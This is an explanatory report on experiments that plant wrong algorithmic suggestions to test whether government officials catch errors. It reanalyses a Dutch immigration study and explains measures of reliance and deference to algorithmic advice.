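# Testing whether officials catch wrong algorithmic advice: experiments with deliberately planted errors

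## Why officials are asked to check algorithmic advice, and how that check can be tested

Many government offices use an algorithm to help decide individual cases. The algorithm uses the details of an application or a person to suggest a decision, such as granting a permit, stopping a benefit or rating someone as high risk. An official then confirms or changes the suggestion. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes judges who see a risk score before ruling on pretrial release or sentencing, and child services workers who see a prediction before choosing which families to investigate.

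Part of an official's job when using algorithmic advice is to notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test whether officials do this by giving people cases to decide, with suggestions attached, and making some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) used this method with Dutch immigration cases.

### Why governments keep a person in the decision

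Governments adopt these systems to cut costs and to make decisions more accurate and more consistent between officials. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. But Green also lists algorithms in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare that had high error rates, and notes that many government algorithms are biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes.

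Another concern is that an algorithm may mishandle people whose circumstances its designers did not foresee. It runs the same procedure on everyone, while officials who deal with the public usually have some discretion to fit a decision to the person. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, argues that algorithms are inadequate where a decision has to consider ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods, and gives justice as an example. Keeping an official involved looks like a way to combine the algorithm's consistency with human judgment.

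Many laws now require a human check on algorithmic decisions. Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and 20 of them prohibit or restrict decisions made by a machine alone. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Token approval by a human may not satisfy such rules. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, looked at a hiring process in which a manager rubber-stamped the rejection of every candidate the system had marked red, and classed those rejections as solely automated decisions.

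Policies that require officials to check algorithmic advice assume that officials are able to do so. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence for this assumption, and that most of the research contradicts it. If Green is right, having an official in the loop does some harm, because it gives the public a false sense of security and gives the agency someone junior to blame. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that simply adding a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) note the irony that agencies often bring in an algorithm because human judgment is flawed, then appoint the same humans to supervise it. They also note that operators have sometimes caught a machine's errors, so the question remains open. Green proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence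 that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, which would require testing that oversight.

### How a suggestion comes about and how it goes wrong

Suppose a country grants work permits to foreigners who have a contract for at least a year and earn at least €3,000 a month. People who graduated from one of the country's own universities in the past three years need to earn only €2,200. An applicant who graduated from one of these universities last summer has a two-year contract and will earn €2,600 a month, so the correct decision is to grant the permit.

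A system can produce suggestions using business rules, which are if-then rules that people write based on law and policy. It checks that the 24-month contract is long enough, sets the salary threshold at €2,200 because the applicant is a recent graduate, checks that the salary meets that threshold, and suggests granting the application. The official can open the list of steps to see the reasons for the suggestion.

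If nobody coded the graduate exception, the system compares €2,600 with €3,000 and suggests a refusal. Janssen and colleagues name such uncoded situations as a typical risk of business rules. Legislators write in general terms, so somebody has to interpret the law before a computer can apply it. That person may misread what the legislators meant or overlook an exception. Conflicts between rules are also hard to find in a large rule set.

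Machine learning uses past decisions instead of a written salary rule. Developers adjust a model until its outputs match, as closely as possible, the decisions officials made on thousands of old applications. For a new file, the model then produces a suggestion, often with a certainty score but no reasons, such as "refuse, 83 per cent". If the graduate exception became law only last year, nearly all the old applicants on €2,600 would have been refused, and the model would repeat a pattern that is no longer lawful. The 83 per cent would not help an official spot the error, because it comes from the same old cases. If past officials had been too hard on applicants from one country, the model could also continue that discrimination.

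Both kinds of system also give wrong advice when the input is wrong. For example, if a clerk types 260 instead of the 2,600 in the contract, both suggest a refusal.

These errors are not equally easy to see. With business rules, an official who opens the steps finds "salary: 260, fail" and may well suspect a typing mistake. With the machine-learning suggestion, the official has to check the whole file because nothing shows which figure mattered. The ICO expects reviewers to find mistakes relatively easily in a basic if-then system and to have more trouble with machine learning. That is plausible for the typing mistake but less obvious for the missing exception, because the list of steps contains only the rules that someone wrote. An official who has never heard of the graduate threshold will see steps that look sound but lead to the wrong result.

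### Ways of responding to a suggestion

In the graduate's case, the system wrongly suggests refusing the permit. An official who grants it anyway has caught the error, while one who refuses it has shown overreliance, which means following a wrong suggestion. The opposite fault is underreliance, which means rejecting a correct suggestion, such as refusing a permit when the system correctly suggests granting it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against overreliance can push people into underreliance, which may harm the person whose case is being decided.

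Automation bias, which is narrower than overreliance, means following a machine's wrong suggestion despite evidence against it that the person could see. If the graduate's diploma is in the file and the official knows the exception, a refusal on the system's suggestion looks like automation bias. If the applicant forgot to enclose the diploma, the official has still followed a wrong suggestion, but nothing visible contradicted it. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, psychologists treat automation bias mainly as a matter of attention, and the likely causes include tiredness, workload, poor training and screen layout. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

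Deference is the overall tendency to follow suggestions, right or wrong. It is neither good nor bad in itself. An official who confirms every suggestion decides as well as the system does but catches none of its errors. One who overturns a third of suggestions at random catches some errors by luck but also rejects many correct ones. An agency wants officials who follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat this as the most demanding form of oversight, above detecting errors, because it also limits the damage the overseer can do.

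### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in the oversight of high-risk systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, who develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that people may trust the output too much or accept it without thinking. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that give people recommendations for decisions. This definition is looser than the psychological one because it doesn't depend on whether the person could have seen evidence against the output. The article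 mentions only awareness of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think courts and regulators should read it as requiring measures that actually make the bias less likely. They see a considerable risk that providers will settle for a notice in the manual. Article 26 separately requires the deployer, such as the immigration office that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

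As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including those in asylum, education and criminal proceedings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", came into force a few days before that date and moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI that falls under EU product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. If a public authority's system is on the market or in service before the new rules start, its provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Lawmakers delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that are to enforce the rules were behind schedule. Plain business rules may fall outside laws of this kind. The ICO considers a small set of explicit if-then rules unlikely to count as AI, though the EU regulation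 lists expert and knowledge-based systems among AI technologies.

### Why office records seldom settle the matter

An agency that wants to know whether its officials catch errors will probably look first at its own records. The ICO's guidance page *Human review* tells organisations that use AI to log every case in which a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. Such a log is useful, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer was right to disagree.

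The number of overrides alone doesn't show how well officials catch wrong advice. Suppose an office logs 1,000 suggestions and 40 overrides. If 40 suggestions were wrong and the officials changed exactly those, the check worked perfectly. But if 100 were wrong, and the officials changed 10 of these and 30 correct ones, they missed 90 errors and added 30. The office then made 120 wrong decisions, 20 more than if the officials had accepted every suggestion.

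To tell the two offices apart, someone has to know the correct answer in each case, and usually nobody does. The file records the official's decision, but that decision is what is in doubt. Appeals help a little, but someone who wrongly received a permit has no reason to file one. And if a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

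Sometimes the parties disagree about what a correct answer would be. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider declares its system fair as long as each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The system then picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's measure. The person overseeing the system may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind that person to the provider's threshold. Correctness is even harder to establish in court proceedings, where a judgment can be assessed only through another legal procedure.

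Proving automation bias after the event is even harder. One bad decision rarely shows it, because the official might have made the same mistake unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawyers to fall back on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions or time stamps for signs that officials were not paying attention. A decision made four seconds after the file was opened may suggest inattention, but it does not show whether the algorithm's suggestion was wrong.

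### What planting errors makes possible

An experiment with planted errors avoids the problem because the experimenters choose the cases and establish the correct decision for each before attaching the suggestions, some of which are deliberately wrong. When a participant confirms or changes a suggestion, the experimenters know at once whether the participant caught an error, missed one or changed a correct suggestion to a wrong one.

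Experimenters can plant errors that have specific causes. Janssen and colleagues used the kinds of failure in the permit example: exceptions that the rules did not cover, skewed training data and wrong input. They also used only cases in which nobody had contested the decision, so that a correct answer existed. But CNIL wanted a person involved for decisions that depend on ethics and social context, and experimenters are least likely to be able to establish a correct answer to those in advance. The method therefore works best for testing whether officials notice errors of fact and law.

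Planting errors also reduces the number of cases a test needs. If a system errs once in a hundred cases, an official has to work through about 3,000 files to encounter 30 wrong suggestions. An experimenter can plant 30 in a much smaller set and show every official the same ones. For organisations already using AI, the ICO's guidance lists similar "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information, as an option for making sure that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

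Planting wrong suggestions is not enough on its own, because people also make mistakes without advice. Some officials would refuse the graduate's permit after reading only the file, because they had forgotten the exception. If three in ten do so with no suggestion on the screen, and four in ten do so when the system wrongly suggests a refusal, the suggestion accounts for only one of those four. Experimenters therefore need either a no-advice group that decides the same cases without suggestions, or the same people deciding comparable cases unaided.

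## The Dutch immigration experiment: thirty cases, three kinds of support, half the suggestions wrong

In an experiment by Janssen and colleagues, participants read 30 immigration cases and granted or rejected each application. They made some decisions without advice, some with a suggestion from business rules and some with a suggestion from machine learning. Half of the suggestions from each source were wrong. Participants averaged 23.20 correct decisions out of 30 without advice, 24.65 with machine learning and 25.80 with business rules.

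Most participants were students on master's programmes that prepare people for government work, and a few were civil servants from a large administrative organisation. None were immigration officers. The researchers also split participants into "experienced" and "nonexperienced", but "experienced" usually meant that the person had once applied for a Dutch residence permit rather than decided on applications.

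### Why the researchers chose immigration cases

The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) decides who may stay in the Netherlands. Since about 2010 it has used INDiGO, a system built on business rules. *Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Office*, an enthusiastic account of the project from Management Innovation eXchange, puts the number of rules at about 65,000. Several Dutch municipalities also use business rules. According to Janssen and colleagues, these organisations were wondering whether to replace their rules with machine learning, and the experiment was meant to help them decide.

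The IND also publishes a lot about how it decides, so the researchers could build realistic cases without access to real files. They studied the service's rules and listed the facts that influence its decisions, including the applicant's country of origin, age, gender, profession, income and reason for coming, and in some cases religion and political convictions. They then wrote asylum requests and residence permit applications around these facts.

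A participant's decision counted as correct if it followed the law and as incorrect if it wrongly granted or refused a permit.

The experiment used only uncontested cases, which removed much of what makes asylum work hard. According to an IND study of its own asylum decisions, staff assess the credibility of each part of a person's story separately and then judge the story as a whole. This takes longest when the story depends on private thoughts and feelings, as with a religious conversion. Participants in the experiment received the facts in a fixed, structured form and only had to apply the law to them. The results therefore apply better to permits with clear criteria than to disputed asylum claims.

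### How the researchers planted the errors

The researchers gave the IND's rules to both kinds of system and then made each of them fail in several ways.

For the business rules, the researchers wrote exceptions and ambiguous wording into the case descriptions. The rules did not cover all the exceptions and could not interpret the ambiguous wording, so some suggestions were wrong. The researchers also applied some rules to situations they were not meant for.

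The researchers trained the machine-learning model partly on skewed data, so it learned some wrong patterns. It also failed to distinguish cases that differed only subtly. The researchers caused further errors in both systems by entering wrong data about the applicant, with mistakes that ranged from obvious to hard to find. Some cases also included legally relevant circumstances that the algorithm did not take into account.

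Some of the wrong suggestions would have granted a permit unlawfully, and others would have refused one unlawfully. Business rules and machine learning gave the same number of wrong suggestions, but Janssen and colleagues do not report whether these fell on the same cases or how many errors of each type there were. These omissions make the two systems harder to compare. If more of the rule-based errors happened to be obvious, participants would have done better with business rules even if the design of the screen made no difference.

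### What participants saw and did

The experiment ran online. A student invited the participants and gave them instructions. Before starting, everyone received the relevant legislation and some background on how the algorithms worked, but nobody told them how often the suggestions would be right.

Without advice, a participant saw the case and an explanation of how to make the decision. With business rules, the screen added one suggestion, and the participant could look up the rules and input data behind it. With machine learning, the screen added a suggestion and an estimate of its certainty, but no reasons.

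Easy and hard cases came in random order. Participants got no feedback, so during the session they could discover that half the suggestions were wrong only by noticing the errors themselves. Some said afterwards that they had improved as they went along, but the researchers did not analyse this.

Participants had to either grant or reject each case. They could not ask for a missing document, consult a colleague or put the case aside. Some found this annoying and a few quit over it, while several others quit because the session took too long. Janssen and colleagues do not report how many people dropped out or which conditions they were in. If people who struggled were more likely to leave, the published scores are somewhat too high. If more of them left one condition than another, the comparison between conditions is also biased.

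A full session of 30 cases took between 20 and 75 minutes, an average of 40 seconds to two and a half minutes per case. The researchers did not record how long each decision took, but they had the impression that experienced participants were faster. They suggest the experiment gives a good indication of what might happen under time pressure. That is doubtful, since they report no time limit and the slowest participants took almost four times as long as the fastest.

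### Who took part, and how many

The researchers originally planned to test public decision-makers, but they could not find enough of them at the IND for a meaningful statistical analysis, so they turned to students. Most were between 22 and 30 years old, and about a quarter said they had some experience in public administration. The researchers saw no reason to think that the few civil servants responded differently, but acknowledged that they could not show this statistically.

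The experienced participants were in practice the international students, who had been through one permit procedure as applicants. That experience may well help with similar cases, but it is very different from that of a caseworker who has decided hundreds of files and seen the system get some of them wrong.

It is unclear how many people took part. The published overview lists 30 experienced and 30 inexperienced participants in each of the three conditions. This could mean 180 people who each worked in one condition, or 60 people who each worked in all three. The researchers analysed the scores as 180 separate observations, which fits the larger number. But they also write that they continued until they had "30 experienced and nonexperienced participants in total" and that they struggled to find enough people. They describe participants receiving cases with no support, machine learning or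 business rules, as if each person worked in all three conditions. These remarks fit 60 people better.

The session times do not settle the matter. If each of the 60 participants decided 30 cases in all three conditions, each made 90 decisions, and the fastest would have averaged only 13 seconds per decision. That seems too quick for reading an immigration case, but the reported times may cover only one set of 30.

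People who saw the same cases in more than one condition could have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the results less reliable. The number of people also affects the statistics.

### The scores

Janssen and colleagues set out to test four hypotheses:

1. People make more correct decisions with algorithms than without.
2. The type of algorithm influences the decisions people make in the same cases.
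3. People make more correct decisions with transparent algorithms.
4. Experienced people make more correct decisions than inexperienced people.

The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30 and the variance, which measures how much scores within a group differed.

| | No advice | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced, average score | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
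| Experienced, average score | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| Everyone, average score | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |
| Inexperienced, variance | 14.92 | 7.43 | 6.37 |
| Experienced, variance | 8.72 | 6.21 | 6.34 |
| Everyone, variance | 15.69 | 9.04 | 8.30 |

Without advice, participants made an average of 6.8 mistakes in 30 cases. With machine learning they made 5.35, and with business rules 4.2, which is 38 per cent fewer than without advice. Scores rose even though half the advice was wrong, but this result depends heavily on the share of errors. Participants were not just accepting the advice, since anyone who followed every suggestion would have got only 15 cases right.

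Janssen and colleagues consider all four hypotheses confirmed, though the second and third both rest on the gap between business rules and machine learning and so amount to one finding. The researchers also conclude that people identified more mistakes with business rules than with machine learning, and that experienced people were better at detecting wrong suggestions. However, they published only total scores, without separate results for correct and wrong suggestions, so the number of errors people caught is unknown.

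The researchers also note that scores varied more without advice than with it, which they take as a sign that algorithms make decisions more consistent. Among inexperienced participants the spread fell substantially, from a typical distance of about 3.9 points from the average without advice to about 2.5 points with business rules. Among experienced participants it hardly changed, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers consider business rules the best choice for consistency, but the difference from machine learning is tiny, and among experienced participants scores varied slightly less with machine learning.

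A smaller spread in scores also does not necessarily mean more consistent decisions. Two officials can both get 25 of the 30 cases right and disagree on ten, if each makes five mistakes on different files. To an applicant, consistency means that the outcome does not depend on which official handles the file. Measuring that would require comparing officials' decisions case by case.

### Checking the statistics

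The published statistical test contains an error, but the main results still hold. The calculations in the rest of this section are not from the paper, but they use only the averages, variances and test results that Janssen and colleagues published.

The researchers compared the groups using analysis of variance, a standard method that divides the differences between group averages by the ordinary differences between people in the same group. The result, called F, should be around 1 if the groups differ only by chance. Janssen and colleagues report an F of 421 for the difference between experienced and inexperienced participants and 86 for the three kinds of support. Such values would be extraordinary in an experiment of this size.

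The method expresses each source of variation as a number called a mean square. It was 496.67 for experience, 101.85 for the kind of support and 8.33 for people within the same group. There was also a mean square of 1.18 for the interaction, which reflects whether the benefit of advice differed between experienced and inexperienced participants. The researchers divided the first two numbers by 1.18 instead of 8.33. The correct values are:

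- experience: 496.67 / 8.33 = 59.6
- kind of support: 101.85 / 8.33 = 12.2

Penn State's course text *Random Effects and Introduction to Mixed Models* explains that dividing by the interaction is right when the conditions in an experiment are a random sample from a larger set. For example, someone might test four randomly picked brands of battery to learn how much brands vary in general. When researchers choose particular conditions in order to compare them, they should divide by the variation within groups. Janssen and colleagues deliberately chose no advice, machine learning and business rules, so the second calculation applies to their experiment. The University of Oslo offers both calculations in its statistics program and describes the one for deliberately chosen conditions as the most usual. Most likely, someone selected the wrong option in a program like this.

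Both differences remain statistically significant after the correction, and the evidence for them is stronger. A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. The published p values were 0.002 for experience and 0.011 for the kind of support, while the corrected ones are far below 0.001. The published F values were larger but gave weaker evidence, because they relied on the mean square for the interaction between experience (two groups) and kind of support (three groups), which is estimated from very little information.

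Two other published numbers do not fit the rest. The researchers report an interaction mean square of 1.18, but the group averages imply about 5.2. They also report a variance of 11.67 for all experienced participants together, but the figures for the separate groups imply about 7.65. Neither mistake changes a conclusion, because the interaction is far from significant either way.

### Did business rules beat machine learning?

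The corrected test shows that the kind of support made a difference, but not which kinds differed from each other. The table below compares them in pairs, assuming that the 180 scores came from 180 different people. The t value is the gap divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the gap is.

| Comparison | Gap in average score | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules and no advice | 2.60 | 4.9 | below 0.001 |
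| Machine learning and no advice | 1.45 | 2.8 | 0.007 |
| Business rules and machine learning | 1.15 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. But each extra comparison is another chance to find a difference by luck, so three comparisons need a stricter threshold. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by three, so p must be below 0.017. By that standard, both kinds of advice are significantly better than no advice, but business rules are not significantly better than machine learning. Tukey's test, which is designed for comparing all pairs of groups, gives the same result. Under Holm's correction, which is less strict, all three differences are significant. The advantage of business rules over machine learning is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

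If the same 60 people worked in all three conditions, the evidence could be stronger, because comparing each person's score with business rules to their score with machine learning would remove differences in general ability. For example, if the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, t would rise to about 3.1, which is significant even after the Bonferroni correction. The calculation requires individual scores, which the researchers did not publish.

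Even a solid difference would not show that visible rules were the cause, because one screen showed rules and the other showed a certainty score. People may have done worse with the score because high scores led them to trust wrong suggestions, not because they lacked reasons. The rules may also have reminded people of the law, which would help them decide correctly even if they ignored the suggestion. The errors themselves may also have been easier to spot in one condition. To test whether showing the rules helps, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same suggestions on the same cases and show the rules to only one group.

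### Did experience help people catch errors?

Experienced participants did better in every condition, and the difference is too large to be chance, even if only 60 people took part. Janssen and colleagues go further and conclude that understanding a decision, combined with experience, matters most for deciding correctly with an algorithm's support. They also write that experienced people were better at detecting the algorithms' wrong suggestions.

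The scores do not support the idea that experience specifically helped people recognise wrong suggestions. If it had, the experienced group's lead should have been larger with advice than without. Instead, it was 4.0 points without advice and about 3 points with it (3.0 with machine learning and 2.9 with business rules). The simplest explanation is that people who had applied for a permit knew more about immigration rules and so decided more cases correctly, with or without advice.

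The data do not rule out a special benefit either. Chance could easily produce the drop from 4 points to 3. Assuming 180 separate people, the true change could be anywhere from a drop of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.8. Experienced participants also had less room to improve, as they already scored 27.27 out of 30 with business rules. Total scores are an imprecise measure for this question anyway, because half of the suggestions were correct. An experienced participant could have caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions, and the two would partly cancel out.

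The groups may also have differed in other ways, since the experience of applying for a residence permit can't be randomly assigned. Students who move abroad for a master's degree may be more motivated than average, or may have taken the task more seriously because they had been in the applicants' position. The experiment offers little guidance on whether an agency's senior caseworkers are better at catching errors than its new recruits.

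### What the researchers recommended

Janssen and colleagues advise agencies that use business rules to be reluctant to switch to machine learning. They also recommend training officials, using algorithms only for suitable decisions and handling exceptions by hand. The warning about machine learning is based on a difference of about one case in 26, measured mostly among students using simplified screens. That is a reasonable call for caution, but an agency would need to test its own systems before basing a purchase on it.

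The researchers also suggest having more than one person check each decision, because no participant detected every wrong suggestion. But they also write that a small portion of participants got all their decisions right. Both statements can be true only if those participants worked without advice, since a perfect score with advice would mean rejecting every wrong suggestion. The stronger argument for a second reviewer is their observation that incorrect decisions did not dominate in any single case. Mistakes seem to have been spread across people and cases, so a second person would often have noticed what the first one missed. The researchers did not test this, and a second official who can see the first one's decision may simply agree with it.

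In 2026, the IND reported that it used AI only for support tasks such as classifying documents, and that staff always decided on applications. Algorithms with fixed rules still help with administrative and repetitive work. The IND lists two algorithms in the Dutch government's public register. One helps experts check whether documents such as birth certificates are genuine, and the other lets staff search for similar asylum applications so that they can decide similar cases consistently. Neither suggests whether to grant or reject an application, so the experiment's machine-learning condition remains hypothetical for the IND, the service on which the researchers modelled it.

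## Measuring error-catching and deference separately

The Dutch experiment gave each participant one score, the number of cases decided correctly. An agency that relies on its officials needs to know how often they reject wrong suggestions and how readily they defer to suggestions in general. A total score mixes the two, and when half the suggestions are wrong, it does not measure general deference at all.

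### Why one score cannot answer both questions

If there are only two options, such as granting or refusing a permit, three numbers determine the score:

- w, the error share, is the fraction of suggestions that are wrong.
- a is the fraction of correct suggestions that the person follows.
- b is the fraction of wrong suggestions that the person follows.

People decide correctly when they follow a correct suggestion or reject a wrong one. Correct suggestions make up 1 − w of the cases, and a person follows a fraction a of them. Wrong suggestions make up the remaining w, and the person rejects a fraction 1 − b. Therefore:

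accuracy = (1 − w)a + w(1 − b)

With w = 0.5, this simplifies to 0.5 + (a − b)/2, so the score depends only on a − b, which is how much more often the person follows correct suggestions than wrong ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones discrimination. Someone who follows almost everything can get the same score as someone who rejects a lot.

Take two invented officials, Eva and Tom.

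| | Eva | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions followed (a) | 100% | 75% |
| Wrong suggestions followed (b) | 50% | 25% |
| Errors caught (1 − b) | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy if half the suggestions are wrong | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy if one in ten is wrong | 95% | 75% |

Suppose two officials, Eva and Tom, review an algorithm's suggestions. Eva misses half of the wrong suggestions but accepts every correct one. Tom misses only a quarter of the wrong suggestions but also rejects a quarter of the correct ones. On a test where half the suggestions are wrong, they get the same score, because each makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. In an office where 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, Eva makes 50 wrong decisions, all of them missed errors. Tom misses 25 errors and rejects 225 correct suggestions, so he makes 250 wrong decisions. Tom is the better choice only if missing an error does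 more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct suggestion.

Real experiments show the same problem. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which one group decided 61.5 per cent of cases correctly. A group in an earlier experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues scored 59.5 per cent. The scores are similar, but the breakdown that Schoeffer and colleagues published implies that Liu's group caught about 13 per cent of the wrong suggestions and the other group about 50 per cent. Liu's group could not tell wrong suggestions from correct ones, following 87 per cent of the former and 85 per cent of the latter. They still scored above 60 per cent because the system was right about two-thirds of the time.

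Schoeffer and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and how people relied on the advice. The simplest way is to publish a and b for each condition. If a paper gives only the accuracy, the error share and the overall fraction of suggestions that people followed (f), a reader can work out the rest for a two-option task:

a = (f + accuracy − w) / (2 − 2w)

b = (f − accuracy + w) / 2w

### What the Dutch averages reveal about caught errors

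Janssen and colleagues did not publish a, b or the overall follow rate, but the averages they reported limit the possible values. The calculation below assumes that every participant who received advice saw 15 wrong suggestions in 30 cases.

With business rules, participants decided 25.80 of 30 cases correctly, or 86 per cent, so a − b was 0.72. With machine learning, they decided 24.65 correctly, or 82 per cent, and a − b was 0.64.

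Participants with business rules made an average of 4.2 mistakes. They caught between 72 per cent of the 15 wrong suggestions, if every mistake was a missed error, and all of them, if every mistake was a rejected correct suggestion. With machine learning, the range is 64 to 100 per cent. If nobody detected every error, as the researchers write, each person missed at least one of the 15, and the upper limit for both kinds of advice falls to 93 per cent.

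Because the ranges overlap so much, the scores do not support the researchers' claim that people caught more errors with business rules. Participants could have caught 75 per cent of errors with business rules and 90 per cent with machine learning and still produced the published averages. In that case, the machine-learning group would have scored lower because it rejected more correct suggestions.

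### Why agreeing with a suggestion does not prove influence

Even when people catch at least 64 or 72 per cent of errors, they may not be checking the suggestions. They can reject a wrong one by deciding the case correctly on their own.

The Dutch participants without advice decided 23.20 of 30 cases correctly, or 77 per cent. If the cases were the same, their decisions would match the suggestions that the other participants saw more often when those suggestions were correct than when they were wrong, by 0.55. Most of the 0.72 difference with business rules could therefore have come from people who ignored the suggestions. Business rules raised the difference by 0.17 from 0.55, and machine learning raised it by 0.10.

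*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports how often people's own decisions can match an AI's advice. Some participants decided before they saw the advice. Their first decisions agreed with it in 89 per cent of cases where it was correct and 26 per cent of cases where it was wrong. When the researchers only counted agreement, people who saw correct advice from the start seemed to follow it more than people who decided first. The ranking reversed once the researchers accounted for first decisions that already agreed with the advice.

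One remedy is to have a separate group decide the same cases without advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. The simulated AI gave wrong advice on images with 60 per cent dark cells. Two groups with AI misclassified 32 and 35 per cent of these images, compared with 4 per cent for an unassisted group, so the wrong advice added about 30 percentage points. On images with 40 per cent dark cells, where the advice was correct, the groups with AI misclassified 5 and 3 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the unassisted group. Averaging the error rates across all images would have hidden these opposite effects.

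In the graduate's permit example, a wrong suggestion raised wrongful refusals from 30 to 40 per cent, so officials caught 60 per cent of the errors. An agency needs this catch rate to know how well applicants are protected, and the 10-percentage-point rise in wrongful refusals to know how much harm the advice does.

### Recording a decision before and after the advice

A no-advice group shows the average effect of suggestions, but not whether a suggestion changed a particular person's mind. To find that out, experimenters can ask each person for a decision, show the suggestion and then ask for a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this procedure.

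Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain the usual way to classify the results, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It looks only at cases where either the person's first decision or the advice was correct, but not both. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Correct AI reliance:** the first decision was wrong, and the person switches to correct advice.
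- **Incorrect self-reliance:** the first decision was wrong, and the person keeps it despite correct advice.
- **Correct self-reliance:** the first decision was right, and the person keeps it despite wrong advice.
- **Over-reliance:** the first decision was right, and the person switches to wrong advice.

If the first decision already agrees with the advice, the experimenter cannot tell whether the person relied on it.

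Two measures summarise the outcomes. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the fraction of wrong first decisions that people fix after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the fraction of right first decisions that people keep despite receiving wrong advice. Ideally, both would be 1.

Suppose an official, Nora, decides 100 applications, and half the suggestions are wrong. Her first decision is right in 80 cases, 40 where the suggestion is correct and 40 where it is wrong.

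| First decision | Suggestion | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | Correct | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Nora's RAIR is 6/10, or 0.60, and her RSR is 30/40, or 0.75. But she caught only 30 of the 50 wrong suggestions, or 60 per cent. RSR is higher because it leaves out the ten cases where Nora had already made the same mistake as the system. The advice did not cause those mistakes, but the applicants still got the wrong decision despite Nora's check.

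Published rates of overreliance can differ for the same reason. Under the older definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, Nora over-relied in all 20 cases where she ended up with the wrong suggestion, but under the definition by Schemmer and colleagues she did so in only ten.

Some measures of deference do not depend on whether the advice was correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the advice, which is 66 per cent for Nora. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. Nora initially disagreed with 50 suggestions and switched in 16 cases, or 32 per cent. Both numbers would be the same if all 16 switches had been mistakes.

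Reporting only one side of reliance can also mislead. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists who trusted the system more had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR. Trust would have looked helpful if only RAIR had been reported, and harmful if only RSR had been. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance.

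RAIR can be hard to estimate for skilled people because it uses only cases they first got wrong. Nora's RAIR is based on ten cases. If an official makes one mistake in 30 unaided decisions, their RAIR is based on at most one case and is almost meaningless.

When a decision is an amount, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first answer and the advice that the person then moves. If an official first sets a benefit at €800, sees a suggestion of €1,000 and settles on €850, the weight is 50/200, or 0.25. Experimenters should calculate it separately for correct and wrong suggestions.

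Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with asking for a first decision. In many workplaces nobody decides before seeing the advice, and people may cling to their first answer. Results from this procedure may therefore not apply to an office where the suggestion is on the screen from the start.

### Following too many suggestions or following the wrong ones

Nora would have been right in 80 cases without advice, but she was right in 76 with it. She may have followed too many suggestions, or the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to separate these two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as how often people choose the AI's suggestion when it differs from their own judgment.

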